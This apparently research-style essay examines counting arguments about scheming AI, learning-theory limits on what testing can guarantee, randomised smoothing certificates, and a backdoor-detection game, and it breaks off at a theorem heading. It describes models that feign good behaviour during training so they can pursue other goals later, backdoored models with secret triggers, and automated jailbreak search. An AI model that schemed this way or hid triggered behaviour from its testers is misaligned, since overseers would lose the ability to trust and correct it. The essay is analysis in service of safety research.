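*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses such an argument about "schemers", models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Developers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes a long series of small changes to the weights, each meant to improve performance on a few examples. Suppose they reward a model for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as collecting gold coins, getting reward, or something that closely matches these. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, because for any of these goals it may be a good strategy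 to collect coins now, avoid modification and pursue the goal later. On this argument, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that get high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't put much weight on it, because it assumes that SGD is about equally likely to select each model. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner by counting restaurants. If the area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still have gone to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Carlsmith also gives an example with a made-up ratio of 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset this ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

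Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think that training avoids them. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. He estimates a probability of about 25% that ordinary training produces a schemer, given a model that has coherent goals, understands its situation and is somewhat better than humans. He bases this estimate partly on other arguments, including some about the path that training takes.

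Belrose and Pope respond that neural networks routinely do well on new data, though a parody of this argument would predict that they don't. In the parody, networks have to implement fairly specific functions to do well on new data, while networks that only memorise the training data can do almost anything on other inputs. There are therefore "more" networks that memorise, and we should expect SGD to select one of them.

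Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. The training data contained 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of these correctly, and almost none of them can add. Belrose and Pope write that the share with more than 50% accuracy on other problems was too small for their software to compute, but we can bound it using logarithms. For the N = 99,999,008 remaining problems, there are at most 2^N ways to choose a set of at least half that a function gets right, and at most 19,999^(N/2) ways to answer the rest. Dividing the product of these two numbers by 19,999^N, the number of ways to answer all N problems, gives a share below one in 10^184,000,000. The actual network nevertheless generalised to problems outside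 its training set.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Goldstein's team added a term to the training objective that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. In one two-class task, their test accuracy was below 53%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. The poisoned networks' weights were also close to those of the ordinary network.

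Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule that we should assign equal probabilities to outcomes when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a probability of 50%.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a random chord (a straight line between two points on a circle) and ask how likely it is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose the chord's distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method spreads the probability evenly over a different quantity, so we have to know how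 the chord was drawn to know which answer is right.

In the discussion of that post, a defender of counting replies that friendly goals occupy a tiny fraction of almost any reasonable space of goals, unless we build very specific information into the space. The post's author answers that probably only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse produce something with legs. Yet evolution has produced legs very often, because it selects for bodies that can move around. We do not know how hard it is to set up a training process that selects for friendliness in a similar way.

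I think the parody succeeds against the strict argument but does less against the hazy one. The fact that SGD avoids one large class of functions does not show that it avoids another. A schemer also does well on both the training data and ordinary test data, so networks' success on test data is not evidence against scheming as it is against memorising. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. To justify a number that low, they need evidence that training disfavours scheming, as well as a refutation of the argument for it.

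There are some reasons to think training disfavours scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can escape. Carlsmith also suspects that training would select against the extra reasoning a schemer has to do. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither comes with a measurement of scheming.

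### Counting weights instead of functions

In the discussion below *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, several people object that the parody counts functions when it should count settings of the weights. Training adjusts the weights, and many settings can compute the same function. If simple functions have more settings than complicated ones, counting settings does not predict that networks memorise.

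A very small network shows how different the two counts can be. Take a single threshold unit with two binary inputs, which outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. Let each of w₁, w₂ and b be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 27 settings. Going through all of them yields 13 different functions:

| Function | Number of settings |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Each of 11 other functions | 1 |

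The two constant functions are 2 of the 13 functions, or about 15%, but 16 of the 27 settings, or about 59%.

The difference grows with the size of the network. Suppose a network has 8 million bits of weights, and storing the training answers in a table takes 4 million bits, while a simple rule that gives the same answers takes 8,000. The table leaves 4 million bits free, so 2^4,000,000 settings of the weights contain it, compared with 2^7,992,000 for the rule. A setting chosen at random from those that fit the data would then almost always give the rule. Real weights don't divide neatly into used and unused bits, so whether networks behave like this is an empirical question.

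Experiments show that the training data alone do not stop a network from memorising, but that a network able to memorise arbitrary labels can still learn something general when the labels have a pattern. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. When the labels were replaced with random ones, the network learned all of them but got only about 10% of new pictures right, the same as guessing. With the true labels and no special measures against memorising, the same network also reached 100% on the training pictures, but it got about 86% of new ones right.

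Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied untrained networks in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes/no output. When its weights were drawn at random, some functions appeared repeatedly, and these were mostly simple, as measured by how well a compression method could shorten their table of outputs. There are 2^128 yes/no functions of seven binary inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so if random weights produced them all equally often, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

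Random sampling's bias towards simple functions matters mainly if training favours similar functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (Mingard et al., 2021) compared the two for networks on image tasks. It estimated how likely random weights that fit the training data are to compute a given function, and how often SGD arrives at that function. The two probabilities were strongly correlated. This is evidence that much of the bias towards simple functions comes from the way weights map to functions, although SGD adds some bias too.

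In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), Mingard and co-authors varied the preference directly, again using yes/no functions of seven binary inputs. They made the random starting weights larger, which weakens the network's bias towards simple functions. Networks with the weaker bias did worse on new inputs when the target was simple. The paper's explanation is that the number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, and that in networks which generalise well the bias is just strong enough to cancel this growth.

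These experiments explain why the addition network could add, but they concern small yes/no functions and image labels rather than the goals of language models. And a simple function isn't necessarily the one we want. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recalls an experiment by Langosco and co-authors (2023) with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right instead of to the coin. Both rules were simple and fitted the training data. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, even though countless stranger rules would still have fitted the data.

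A preference for simplicity makes any particular choice of Arvan's date very unlikely, but it counts much less against there being some such date. Another commenter there calls counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin, and a calculation shows why. Suppose each rule that takes n bits to write down has weight 2^(−n). If "tell the truth" takes K bits, "until a certain date, then lie" takes another c bits, and the date itself takes 20 bits, then each dated rule has weight 2^(−K−c−20). There are 2^20, or about a million, dates, so all the dated rules together have weight 2^(−K−c), which is 2^(−c) times the weight of the plain rule.

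The number of dates has cancelled out, so only c matters. We could allow a billion dates instead of a million, and their total weight would stay the same because each date would take ten more bits to write down. If c is 10, the plain rule has about a thousand times as much weight as all the dated ones together, and if c is 1, it has only twice as much. Nobody knows what c would be for a real language model, or whether training follows this weighting closely enough for the calculation to apply. But the calculation shows that bad rules can be unlikely in total even when there are very many of them, and that their total weight can still matter even when each one is complex.

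### The claim that safe networks have zero volume

Yao considers the volume of the set of safe networks in the space of all weights, which is a continuous version of counting functions. Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A set has measure zero if we can cover it with a list of boxes whose total volume is as small as we like. For example, a line in a plane has measure zero because it has no area.

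Yao claims that, for ReLU networks, the set of robustly safe policies has measure zero. He calls a policy robustly safe if, for every input x, no input within a small distance of x leads to a catastrophic output. Because every input is within that distance of itself, this just means that no input leads to a catastrophic output.

A network with one unit is enough to refute the claim. Let f(x) = ReLU(wx + b) on the domain [0, 1], and let outputs above 1 be catastrophic. The largest output occurs at x = 0 or x = 1, so the network is safe exactly when b ≤ 1 and w + b ≤ 1. If w and b each range from −2 to 2, the possible settings form a square of area 16. The safe settings cover an area of 10, or 62.5% of the square.

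In his proof sketch, Yao argues that the boundary between safe and unsafe networks has a lower dimension than the space of weights, and that a small change to the weights can always turn a safe network into an unsafe one. The boundary in the example does have a lower dimension, since it consists of pieces of straight lines. But this doesn't make the safe region thin, and a network well inside the region stays safe under any sufficiently small change. Yao then infers that the safe set has no interior, and from this that it has measure zero. The step from no interior to measure zero is also invalid. The irrational numbers between 0 and 1 contain no interval, since there are fractions everywhere between them, but their total length is 1.

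The example reflects a general fact about ReLU networks on a bounded domain. A small enough change to the weights changes the output only slightly, at all inputs at once. So if a network satisfies a limit with a margin, every network whose weights lie in some small ball around the first network's weights also satisfies it, and that ball has positive volume.

The set of parameter settings that meet a specification can have measure zero when the specification requires exact values. For the one-unit network to compute f(x) = x on all of [0, 1], w must be 1 and b must be 0, a single point with no area. If we allow an error of up to 0.1, every setting with b between −0.1 and 0.1 and w + b between 0.9 and 1.1 works, and these settings cover an area of 0.04. For a smaller tolerance ε > 0, the area is 4ε², which shrinks quickly as ε decreases but never reaches zero.

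With more weights, the acceptable share of the space can shrink much faster. If a million weights each had to lie in a particular tenth of their range, the acceptable settings would make up only one part in 10^1,000,000 of the space. So a defender of Yao could drop the claim about measure zero and say instead that the volume is positive but extremely small. This may well be true of many useful specifications. For example, the set of networks that can add four-digit numbers is probably tiny.

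Yao also reports an experiment that fits this weaker claim better than his theorem. He drew 50,000 random linear policies and estimated how often each was hazardous. For 186 of them (0.372%), the probability of a hazard was below his threshold of 0.01. He presents this as support for the theorem, but if the policies below the threshold had measure zero, random draws from a continuous distribution would practically never include one.

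He further argues that training would almost never find such a thin set, and that a network with a million weights would need about 2^1,000,000 random starting points. This would matter if developers drew weights at random, but they use gradient descent, which moves downhill on the training objective. For example, the objective (w − 1)² + b² is lowest at the single point w = 1, b = 0. If each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient, it multiplies the distance to that point by 0.8. After 50 steps the distance is about 0.000014 times its starting value, wherever training starts. The target has measure zero, but training gets as close to it as we like. The difficulty with safety is finding an objective whose low points are safe networks, and the volume of the safe set has little bearing on that.

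The choice of measure also matters. A real computer can store only finitely many settings of the weights, as Carlsmith also notes when discussing counting goals. Any finite set has Lebesgue measure zero, so all the networks a given computer could store, safe and unsafe together, have zero volume. If we count the settings instead, any safe network among them makes up a positive fraction of the total.

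Another of Yao's theorems counts functions. If only one of N possible behaviours is safe, he takes the safe fraction to be 1/N, and his example of a safe behaviour is the function that always returns 0. For yes/no functions of two binary inputs, this fraction is 1/16, or about 6%. But 12 of the threshold unit's 27 settings, or about 44%, compute the function that always returns 0.

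## What finite samples can guarantee

Random tests can put an upper bound on how often a network fails, even if the tester knows nothing about its weights. If the network fails on a randomly drawn input with probability p, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 0.05. A tester who sees no failure in 3,000 trials can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. The 95% describes the method, because a network that fails more often than this would pass all 3,000 trials less than 5% of the time.

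A failure rate of 0.1% allows a million failures in a billion uses. If none of n trials fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so lowering it to one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. The calculation does not depend on the size of the input domain, so it applies to uncountably many inputs as well as to a few thousand.

The calculation assumes that inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests of one rare type and on no others, and this type makes up one in a thousand test inputs. The failure rate in testing is then 0.01%, and there is a 74% chance that 3,000 trials include no failures. If half of the requests in deployment are of this type, the failure rate rises to 5%. We can still guarantee a weaker limit if no set of inputs is more than k times as likely in deployment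 as in testing, because the failure rate is then at most k times as high. In this example k is 500, so a limit of 0.1% in testing becomes 50% in deployment. There may be no such k when people search for failing inputs and use them on purpose.

### Choosing a function from a class

The tester must also fix the network before drawing the tests. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 networks on the same 3,000 inputs, and each fails 0.1% of the time. About 50 will pass every test by luck. Training makes a similar selection on a much larger scale, using the examples to pick one of all the functions the network can represent. A guarantee based on those same examples has to allow for every function that training could have chosen.

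For a class of N functions, the correction is simple. Any one function with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so the probability that at least one such function fits them all is at most N(1 − ε)^m. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A network with 1,000 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^16,000 functions. If about 1.1 million training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, then with probability at least 95%, every one of these functions that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most 1% on new examples from that distribution.

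This is a simple case of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. A class is PAC learnable if it meets the condition in the learning row of the first section's table. The sample complexity is the smallest number m of examples that is enough for a given ε and δ. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) defines the term more strictly, as the number of samples at which measured and true performance differ by at most ε for all models in the class at once.

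With real-valued weights, N is infinite, so ln N is no use. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension replaces it. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of yes/no labels. For rules of the form "yes if x is at least t", it is 1, because a single point can get either label but no such rule labels a smaller number yes and a larger one no. For a single threshold unit with two real inputs, it is 3, because a straight line can separate the corners of a triangle in every possible way but can't do this for any set of four points.

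To see why the sample must grow with the VC dimension d, take d points on which the class can produce every pattern, and choose their labels by tossing a coin. A learner that has seen at most half of the points knows nothing about the labels of the others and gets half of those wrong on average. Its expected error rate is therefore at least 25% if all d points are equally likely. In the other direction, a class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most about (em/d)^d ways once m exceeds d, where e is about 2.718. This grows much more slowly than 2^m, so an infinite class can be treated almost like a finite one. For a learner that returns any function in the class that fits all the examples, a constant times

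(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough. No learner can succeed for every target and distribution with fewer than a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. A class of yes/no functions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite (apart from some technical conditions on uncountable domains).

ReLU networks of a fixed shape have finite VC dimension, even with weights of unlimited precision. Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian proved in 2019 that the VC dimension of a network with W weights and L layers is at most a constant times WL ln W, and that some networks reach a constant times WL ln(W/L). *How hard is learning to cut?* (2025) points out that the lower bound assumes W is large compared with L. The assumption comes from "bit extraction", a construction that packs many labels into the digits of a weight and uses later layers to read them out. Berner and colleagues cite a similar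 result for networks with real-valued outputs, in which on the order of D/ε² examples give an average squared error of ε, where D is a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions.

These bounds are often too weak to explain how well a trained network does. The network from the previous section that memorised random labels for 50,000 photographs could apparently produce any labelling of them, so a sample of 50,000 is too small for the VC bound to give a useful limit on its error. Yet the same network did well on new photographs after training on the true labels. The bound must hold for every target in the class, including random labels, and it ignores any preference for simple functions.

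### An unlearnable class with one parameter

A class can have infinite VC dimension with only one parameter. Take the rule "yes if sin(ax) is positive", where a is a real number. To label the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on up to 10^(−n) in any pattern we like, we set

a = π(1 + the sum of 10^i over every i for which the point 10^(−i) should get a no).

For the pattern yes, no, yes on three points, this gives a = 101π. Then ax is 10.1π at the first point, 1.01π at the second and 0.101π at the third, so the sine is positive, negative and positive, as required.

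The same construction works for any n. At the point 10^(−j), each term of the sum with i greater than j adds an even multiple of π, which leaves the sine unchanged. The term with i = j, present only if the label should be no, adds π and flips the sign. The remaining terms sum to a positive amount below π/9, which is too small to change the sign.

So this class is not PAC learnable, though the class of ReLU networks with a million weights is. The construction uses only whole multiples of π as values of a, so it needs only countably many rules, and its points form a countable list too. Uncountability is therefore not the cause. Storing a at finite precision does bound the VC dimension. With 16 bits there are at most 65,536 rules, so the VC dimension is at most 16.

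Even for the easiest classes, PAC learning does not guarantee that the learned rule is right on every input. One such class, discussed above, is the set of rules "yes if x is at least t" on the numbers from 0 to 1. After 1,000 random examples, t is narrowed down to a gap between two neighbouring examples, about 0.002 wide on average. More examples shrink this gap but never close it. Any guess inside the gap has a low error rate, but unless the learner happens to guess t exactly, it misclassifies the uncountably many numbers between its guess and t.

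### The cost of accuracy at every input

With real-valued outputs we can ask for something weaker than equality, namely an output within ε of the target at every input. Berner and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks this can take an impossibly large number of samples. In their theorem, the unknown target can be any ReLU network with d inputs between 0 and 1, L layers of up to 3d units and weights no larger than c. The learner sees exact values of the target at m points. It may choose each point after seeing the earlier values, use randomness and compute for as long as it likes. If it must come within ε of every such network at every input, it needs at least

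m ≥ (c^L (3d)^(L−2) / (512ε))^d

samples. With 15 inputs, seven layers, c = 2 and ε = 1/1024, this is more than 10^160, or about the square of the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the universe. A network of this size has only 11,116 weights.

The proof works like the first section's example of adding a narrow spike to the tent function. The class contains functions that are zero except for a bump in one small cube, which can be anywhere. If there are more separate cubes than samples, at least one cube contains no sample. The learner cannot distinguish the function with a bump in that cube from the function that is zero everywhere, so its error on one of them must be at least half the bump's height. In d dimensions, the number of separate cubes of width w grows like (1/w)^d. Depth makes the error larger because each layer can multiply the slope, which allows bumps that are both narrow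 and high. Choosing the sample points at random does not help, because with enough cubes, at least half of them contain no sample.

Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed, with the same factor ε^(−d). The learner uses the grid method from the first section and takes the steepness to be the largest that any network in the class can have. In both bounds, halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 2^d, which is 32,768 for a network with 15 inputs.

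Their experiments show a milder version of the problem. In 8,640 runs, they trained networks to imitate target networks with random weights and one or three inputs, using between 100 and 100,000 samples. The largest error was clearly higher than the average error. In one example with 100 samples, it was about eleven times the average because the target had spikes between the samples.

The theorem is about the worst target in the class, and most targets may be much easier. It assumes that the learner knows nothing about the target except the network's shape and the limit on its weights. If we know that the target is a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m, m samples determine it exactly. The theorem also doesn't apply to someone who can read the weights.

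*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) extends these results to functions that ReLU networks with n weights can approximate to within n^(−α). If α = 10, doubling the number of weights cuts the error by a factor of about a thousand. For some classical methods, such as polynomials, the error falls as quickly with the number of samples as with the number of parameters. For this class of functions, the paper proves that the guaranteed bound on the largest error can't fall faster than about N^(−1/d) with N samples, where d is the input dimension, however large α is. For operators, whose inputs are themselves functions, the bound can't fall as fast as any fixed positive power of 1/N.

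Networks with tanh units, which rise smoothly from −1 to 1, need a different argument, because they can't be exactly zero on a region without being zero everywhere. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, assume that the computer rounds values below some threshold to zero. A bump whose tails are below the threshold then becomes exactly zero outside its cube. In their example, with 15 inputs, 12 layers of width 45, weights up to 2 and a threshold of 10^(−69), even 10^71 samples leave a worst-case error of at least 0.49. The threshold is realistic for 32-bit numbers, which round anything below about 10^(−45) to zero. The 64-bit format can store values much smaller than 10^(−69), so the theorem would need more layers.

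Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, prove that, without rounding, almost every choice of 2P + 1 points is enough to distinguish any two tanh networks with P parameters that compute different functions. A network of the shape in the 12-layer example has 21,466 parameters, so its exact values at 42,933 such points would determine its output at all of its uncountably many inputs. No finite set of points does this for ReLU networks in general, since a spike can always fit between them. Tanh networks can't have such isolated spikes, because a tanh network that is zero throughout any small region is zero everywhere.

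The theorem also covers small errors in the measured values. If we exclude certain degenerate weights and keep the rest within a closed and bounded set, the largest error over the domain is at most a constant times the measurement and fitting errors. The finite-precision paper implies that this constant can be huge. For any choice of up to 10^71 sample points, there are two networks whose values differ by at most 2 × 10^(−69) at those points but by about 0.5 somewhere else. The constant in any bound that covers both networks must therefore be at least about 10^68.

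### Learnability and the continuum hypothesis

Whether a class is learnable can depend on the axioms of mathematics. *Learnability Can Be Undecidable* (Ben-David et al., 2019) shows this for an unusual learning problem. The learner sees m random draws from an unknown distribution that puts all its probability on finitely many numbers between 0 and 1. It must then name a finite set of numbers that captures, say, at least two thirds of the probability. The same m has to work for every such distribution, whether it is spread over ten numbers or a billion, so returning only the numbers drawn is not enough.

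If the possible numbers formed a countable list, this would be easy. The learner would return everything on the list up to the furthest number it had drawn. If the numbers beyond some point on the list held more than a third of the probability, m draws would miss them all with probability less than (2/3)^m.

The real numbers between 0 and 1 do not form such a list. But suppose the continuum hypothesis is true, so no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Then we can order the real numbers so that only countably many come before any given one, and give each number x its own list of the numbers before it. The learner takes the drawn number x that comes last in the ordering. All the other drawn numbers are on x's list, and the learner returns x together with everything on that list up to and including the drawn number furthest down it.

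The returned set is finite, contains all the draws and depends only on x and y. With 40 draws, there are at most 1,600 ways to choose x and y. If the set for a particular choice captures less than two thirds of the probability, the other 38 draws all fall into it with probability at most (2/3)^38. Adding this up over all 1,600 choices, the learner fails with probability below 0.1%.

Ben-David and co-authors prove that no learner can solve the problem if there are infinitely many sizes of set between the whole numbers and the real numbers. Gödel showed that the standard axioms cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it. The axioms are also consistent with there being infinitely many sizes in between. They therefore do not settle whether the problem is learnable.

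The result requires an uncountable domain of exact real numbers, and it allows the learner to be any mathematical function, even one that no program can compute. The learner above relies on an ordering of the real numbers whose existence follows from the axioms, but which gives no usable procedure. The result has no consequences for what a real network can learn, because a computer with 64-bit numbers has at most 2^64 possible inputs, and the learner can return all of them and capture all the probability.

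### The claim that human-level AI is unlearnable

Van Rooij and co-authors (2024) claim to have proved that systems like language models cannot feasibly learn human-level intelligence from data. Their proof relies on widely believed but unproved assumptions about which problems have efficient algorithms. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, replies that their proof instead shows that such systems can't learn some of the functions from which a computer can efficiently produce samples.

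That is a much weaker conclusion. AES encryption with a fixed secret key, discussed earlier, is probably unlearnable from examples, yet networks can still learn to add. To show that human behaviour is unlearnable, and not just that some functions are, van Rooij and co-authors would have to show that human behaviour contains one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy thinks nobody is close to proving anything like this, partly because cognitive science does not describe human behaviour precisely enough. Another reason is that a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in most cases.

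Guerzhoy also argues against the assumptions themselves. Physical processes on Earth produced people who speak. If producing such beings were intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened or it is false that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve). This argument is weaker than his reply to the proof. Intractability describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and evolution solved one problem of a fixed size, using vast resources. Evolution also did not learn from a sample of human behaviour, so its success is weak evidence about whether learning from such a sample is tractable.

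### Counting mistakes without a distribution

In online learning, the learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts a label for each, and then finds out whether it was right. A mistake bound limits the number of errors on any sequence of inputs, including one chosen by an opponent, so it needs no assumption about where the inputs come from. For example, if one of N known rules is always right, the learner can follow the majority of the rules that have made no mistake so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

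The best possible mistake bound for a class is its Littlestone dimension. This is the depth of the deepest complete tree of inputs in which each yes or no answer leads to the next input and every path agrees with some function in the class. The rules "yes if x is at least t" on the real numbers from 0 to 1 have infinite Littlestone dimension, though their VC dimension is 1. An opponent can ask about the midpoint of the interval where t might be, declare the learner's prediction wrong, and repeat this forever in the half that remains. With only 2^16 possible thresholds, the opponent can force at most 16 mistakes.

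*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) applies mistake bounds to language models. It treats each safe response as a set of tokens, and the model as an online learner that predicts whether each token belongs to the safest response. No such learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses. Manurangsi and Rubinstein showed in 2017 that, if certain logic problems take exponential time even for randomized algorithms, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor, even given a complete table of the sets and their elements. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that alignment can be unpredictable for both developers and attackers, since neither can calculate the bound.

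The hardness result is about approximating the best mistake bound, and a looser bound can still be easy to find. With a million known safe responses, the majority method makes at most 19 mistakes. This bound holds only for a learner that uses the method and gets the right answer after every token, and a chatbot usually gets no such correction. For the same reason, the Littlestone dimension does not predict what a particular trained model will do. The benefit against attackers also seems doubtful, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and Spelda and Stritecky cite automated searches that find such prompts without calculating a mistake bound.

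### Randomised smoothing

Samples can support a claim about uncountably many inputs if we first change the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. For an image x, g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return after we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.

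Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f returns A for noisy copies of x with probability p > 1/2. We now move x by a distance r in some direction and want to know whether g can change its answer. We know nothing else about f, so we consider the f for which the move does the most damage. A point that lies t units from x along the direction of the move becomes

exp((rt − r²/2)/σ²)

times as likely as a noisy copy. This factor grows with t, so the worst f returns B for all points beyond a certain value of t, and A for all the others. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Since f returns A with probability p before the move, the cut-off is at t = σΦ⁻¹(p). After the move, the noise is centred on t = r, and f returns A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This is more than 1/2 as long as

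r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the label is the same at every point within 0.64 of x. If there are more than two classes and the runner-up has probability q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f, because f might be the worst case.

As with the Lipschitz constant in the first section, this proof combines samples with a limit on steepness. Here the noise creates the limit, whatever f is. If we apply Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class, the result changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. A narrow spike in f affects only a small share of the noisy copies.

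We can't calculate p exactly for a large network, but we can estimate it by the method from the start of this section. The tester generates the noise, so the samples come from the right distribution. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound for p with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the certified radius is about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports results on MNIST digits that are consistent with this maximum radius. At σ = 0.25, the methods it compares certify between 69% and 97% of test images as correct at radius 0.75, and none at radius 1.

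In 2019, smoothing was the only method that could certify classifiers on full-size pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues got these results on 500 test images:

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct without certification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These distances are small. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change by 255, or a thousand pixel values to change by 8 each. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

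Later methods remove most of the noise before classification. In 2023, Carlini and co-authors did this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, and reported 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on their method, using a classifier that gets 88.6% of clean ImageNet images right. Taking five votes instead of one raised the method's certified accuracy but lowered its accuracy on clean images.

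Each certificate covers the ball around one image and has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. It applies to the ideal g, but a deployed program has to estimate g from a limited number of noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues' program abstains when the vote is too close. With σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images when it used 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can't change g's answer, but may be able to make the vote so close that the program usually abstains.

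## When a learnable class makes a hidden change detectable

Random tests can bound how often a network fails, but they rarely show whether it fails on a particular input. In an earlier example, adding three ReLU units changed a network's output at one untested point without changing any test result. But if the original network belongs to a class of functions that is easy to learn, a tester can use examples from other inputs to predict its output at that point, then compare the prediction with the output of the network being tested.

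Christiano, Hilton and two colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turn this idea into a theorem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its behavior on inputs that activate a secret trigger but leaves it the same on almost all others.

### The game

The functions in the theorem take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. They all belong to one class, such as the functions that networks of a given shape can compute. An attacker and a defender play the following game:

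1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses an altered function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on a random input from D it may differ from f with probability at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*.
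5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is correct for f, and rejecting is correct for f*.

The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The defender gets a full description of one function (for a network, its weights) and can evaluate it on as many random inputs from D as needed, but does not have the other function to compare it with.

A single detection method must work for every distribution, every original function in the class and every altered function that step 3 allows. The guarantee is probabilistic because the trigger and the defender's samples are random. It also covers only changes to the original function f, so a defender who accepts an input where f itself gives a harmful answer still wins the game.

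### Why the trigger must be random

Both functions come from the same class and agree almost everywhere, so either could pass for an altered version of the other. The attacker must commit to f before seeing the trigger, which breaks this symmetry.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with indicator functions, each of which returns 1 at a single string and 0 at all others. Suppose D is uniform and the attacker could see x* before choosing f. The attacker could then choose the indicator of x* as f and the indicator of another random string as f*. These differ at only two of the 2^n inputs, or about two in a million for 20-bit strings. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives the indicator of a random string and an unrelated random input. No method can tell the two cases apart, so the defender wins at most half the time, even though the class has VC dimension 1.

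In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f before the trigger x* is drawn at random. If f is the indicator of a string a, then x* is almost certainly a different string, where f returns 0. The only function in the class that returns 1 at x* is the indicator of x*, so the attacker has to choose that one. A defender who rejects whenever the function returns 1 then loses only if x* is a, which has a chance of about one in a million for 20-bit strings.

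### The theorem

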